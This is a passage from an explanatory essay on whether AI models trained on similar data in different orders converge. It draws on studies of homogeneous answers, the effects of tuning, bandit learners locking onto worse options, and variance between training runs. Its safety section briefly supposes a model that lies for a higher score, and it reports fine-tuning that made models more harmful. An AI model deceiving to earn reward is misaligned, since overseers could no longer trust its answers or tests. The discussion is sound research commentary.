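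Random pairs of answers mostly come from different requests, though, and answers to the same request share a topic even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained, but less than the first comparison suggested.

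*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided embeddings by asking for single words. It put 96 requests to 105 models, eight times each. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked to name a tree, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked just to pick a word.

People's answers vary more than the models' do. In an earlier survey of US students, 31% named oak first. Across 20 categories covered by both studies, the most common answer accounted for 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers. The comparison is rough, because the students listed as many examples as they could while the models gave only one.

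Parikh found that answers became more typical in newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models, but less typical in several recent Claude models. Parikh found no clear overall trend when comparing only models of the same tier, such as small or flagship.

### Common causes of agreement

None of these studies varied the order of training. Models from different developers learn from much of the same web text, may train on text that other models wrote, and go through similar tuning. Any of these could make them agree.

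In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models from different developers answered ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems. They made similar errors about the same features, and the paper points to the web text they have in common. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may give similar open-ended answers because they share data pipelines or were trained on text written by models, but could not test either explanation because developers keep training details private.

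Parikh could examine the effect of tuning because some developers release a copy of their model after each stage. Instruction tuning raised the share of OLMo 3.1 32B's answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models from 23% to 54%. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning then changed little. Part of the increase came from learning to answer questions at all. When Parikh compared probabilities instead, the untuned models already ranked the most common answer first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Pretraining seems to supply much of the preference for common answers, and instruction tuning leads models to act on it.

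Later training can also make models answer differently. Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 came from the same pretraining run, but their most frequent answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories.

Two systems trained on the same data in different orders would share the web text, any text written by models, and the tuning examples, so they might agree at least as often as models from different developers do. As with representations, though, we can't tell from current systems what an unusual order would do.

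### High and low path dependence

Since at least 2022, AI safety researchers have debated how much the details of training affect the way a finished model generalises. The two sides make different predictions:

| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Generalise differently | Generalise alike |
| Tests partway through training | Usually still hold at the end | May not hold, because later training replaces early features |
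| Early interventions | Can have lasting effects | Wear off |
| Predicting how a model generalises | Requires following its training step by step | Requires knowing which solutions training favours |
| Safety findings about one model | May not apply to a retrained copy | Should apply to a retrained copy |

Low and high path dependence each have an advantage and a drawback for safety. Suppose tests show that a model answers honestly even when a lie would earn it a higher score. If path dependence is low, a developer who retrains the model can expect the same result, but would struggle to correct a dishonest model through changes early in training. If path dependence is high, early changes could correct a dishonest model, but each retrained copy would need its own tests.

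A safety finding about one copy of a model can hold for other copies in general but not in detail. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned five copies of each model on each dataset, changing only the random seed. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, but by different amounts. It is even harder to predict which requests a model will refuse, since Chang and colleagues found that identically trained models refuse different ones.

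Some predictions in a column can also be true while others are false. For example, repeated runs might all reach the same solution even though a deliberate intervention could lead to another. In the earlier hill example, a weight that starts at 0.05 ends at +1 whichever lesson comes first, but lowering it by 0.1 before training would send it to −1. Agreement between ordinary runs therefore doesn't show that early interventions are useless.

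Another objection is that a model can be sensitive to the data it is trained on without being sensitive to the order of that data. If a developer adds examples of honest behaviour early in training and the model becomes more honest, the extra examples may have caused the change regardless of when they came. The studies of safety data show how easily the timing and amount of data can change together.

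If every training step uses the gradient averaged over the whole dataset, the order of the data has no effect on the model, though the choice of data can still affect it. Order matters in ordinary training because each step uses only one batch. Evidence that the choice of data strongly affects a model therefore doesn't show how much the order matters.

### When behaviour determines the data

Comparing "the same data in a different order" assumes that the data exist before training starts. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own actions, so a small difference in early behaviour can change the data it learns from later.

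Suppose a learner chooses repeatedly between two options. Option A gives one point 80% of the time and option B gives one point 40% of the time. The learner keeps an average of the points each option has given, with both averages starting at zero. It always chooses the option with the higher average, or picks at random if they are equal.

Until the learner gets its first point, both averages are zero and it picks at random. After that, the average of the option that gave the point stays above zero, so the learner chooses that option forever. In each round before the first point, the learner gets a point from A with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and from B with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. One learner in three therefore gets its first point from B and keeps choosing B, even though A is better.

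Two such learners can start out identical and face the same options, yet one ends up with a long record of A and the other with a long record of B. No reordering can turn one record into the other. If both learners could see the reward from each option in every round, they would eventually prefer A.

This learner stops exploring as soon as it gets a point. Reinforcement learning for language models usually changes the probability of each choice more gradually, but some gradual methods can also get stuck on one choice. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) studied natural policy gradient, which makes a choice more likely if its reward is above a baseline. In one example, the better option always gives a reward of 1 and the worse one always gives 0. If the baseline is −1, even a reward of 0 is above it, so choosing the worse option makes that option more likely to be chosen again.

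Suppose the learner starts with a 50% chance of choosing the better option and has a learning rate of 0.5. That chance falls to 27% after the learner chooses the worse option once, and to 16% after it does so twice. The paper proves that a learner of this kind has a nonzero probability of choosing the worse option forever.

Whether a learner gets permanently stuck on a worse option depends on the learning method. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that a method can be guaranteed to find the best option only if it doesn't commit to worse ones too quickly. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that a plain stochastic gradient method has zero probability of settling permanently on a worse option.

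That guarantee applies only given unlimited time. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) shows that when two options are almost equally good and the rest are much worse, policy gradient can in effect pick one of the two at random, unless the learning rate is very small. If it picks the worse one, it may take a long time to recover.

Language models can often earn the same reward with many different styles and methods. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on known mixtures of data, then used reinforcement learning to improve their mathematics. Each model came to favour one pattern of output from its pretraining data. Models of different sizes settled on different patterns even when trained on the same mixture. This is an effect of size, not order, but it shows that the same data can lead to more than one outcome.

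Scores vary little between runs. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three runs started from the same model and differed in the order of 80 training tasks and in the random choices the model made while attempting them. After 100 updates, the models succeeded on 46.8%, 48.0% and 48.8% of tests similar to their training, and on 42% to 44% of less familiar ones. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code, the standard deviation between runs was at most about 0.5 percentage points for models with 32 billion weights and 0.7 to 1.0 for models with 7 billion.

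Reinforcement learning is sometimes only slightly more variable than supervised training. *SD-Search* (2026) trained models to answer questions using a search tool, with five seeds for each method. The standard deviation of the average score was 0.8 points for two reinforcement-learning methods and 0.7 for a supervised one.

Other aspects of behaviour can be less stable. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that must decide whether to act or hold back, and examined whether their stated reasoning is faithful. In three runs that rewarded accuracy, the paper's measure of behavioural dependence was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Results varied more between runs than between rewarding accuracy and rewarding faithfulness, so a single run could have led to the wrong conclusion about which reward works better.

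### The case for and against agreement

Agreement is easiest to expect on questions that data or proof can settle. If two models each answer 99% of such questions correctly, they must agree on at least 98% of them. As models become more accurate, training order can affect their answers less, though it may still affect how they reach them.

To extend this case to other questions, we must also assume that shared data lead models to the same answers even when those answers are wrong or no answer is right. The studies of shared mistakes and of one-word answers such as "oak" and "serendipity" support this assumption. But the models in those studies were also tuned similarly, so it is unclear how much of their agreement came from the data alone.

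The case against agreement begins with situations that the training data do not cover. As in the earlier example of x and x², more than one solution fits the data, so something else must determine which one a model learns. This doesn't by itself imply disagreement, because if training always favours the simpler function, every run will give the same answer.

Training order makes models disagree only if it affects which solution a model finds and later training doesn't remove the effect. Both conditions held for the internal features of LeDoux's networks, where the order of the training pairs determined which frequencies the networks used, but the networks still gave nearly the same answers. For large language models, neither condition has been tested much in situations unlike their training. Reinforcement learning is a further reason to expect disagreement, because early differences between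 models can change what they learn from later.

Two models could make identical predictions and still give different advice, because data can't settle questions of value. Suppose a patient with an inherited disease doesn't want a doctor to warn the patient's sister, who may have it too. Data can show how likely the sister is to be ill and what most people think the doctor should do, but not how much weight privacy deserves against her health.

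Current models may still agree about many such choices. Parikh cites a test by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, in which different models made nearly identical choices. Similar tuning could produce this agreement, and tuning on the same examples in a different order might preserve it. Agreement on familiar dilemmas is weaker evidence that models would agree on new ones, because the tuning examples may include nothing similar.

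Small disagreements also matter more when models act over long periods. Suppose two models make the same decision 99% of the time, and their disagreements occur at random. The chance that they agree on 100 decisions in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once they choose differently, they may face different situations, as the learners with two options did. A test that gives both models the same list of questions would not detect this divergence.
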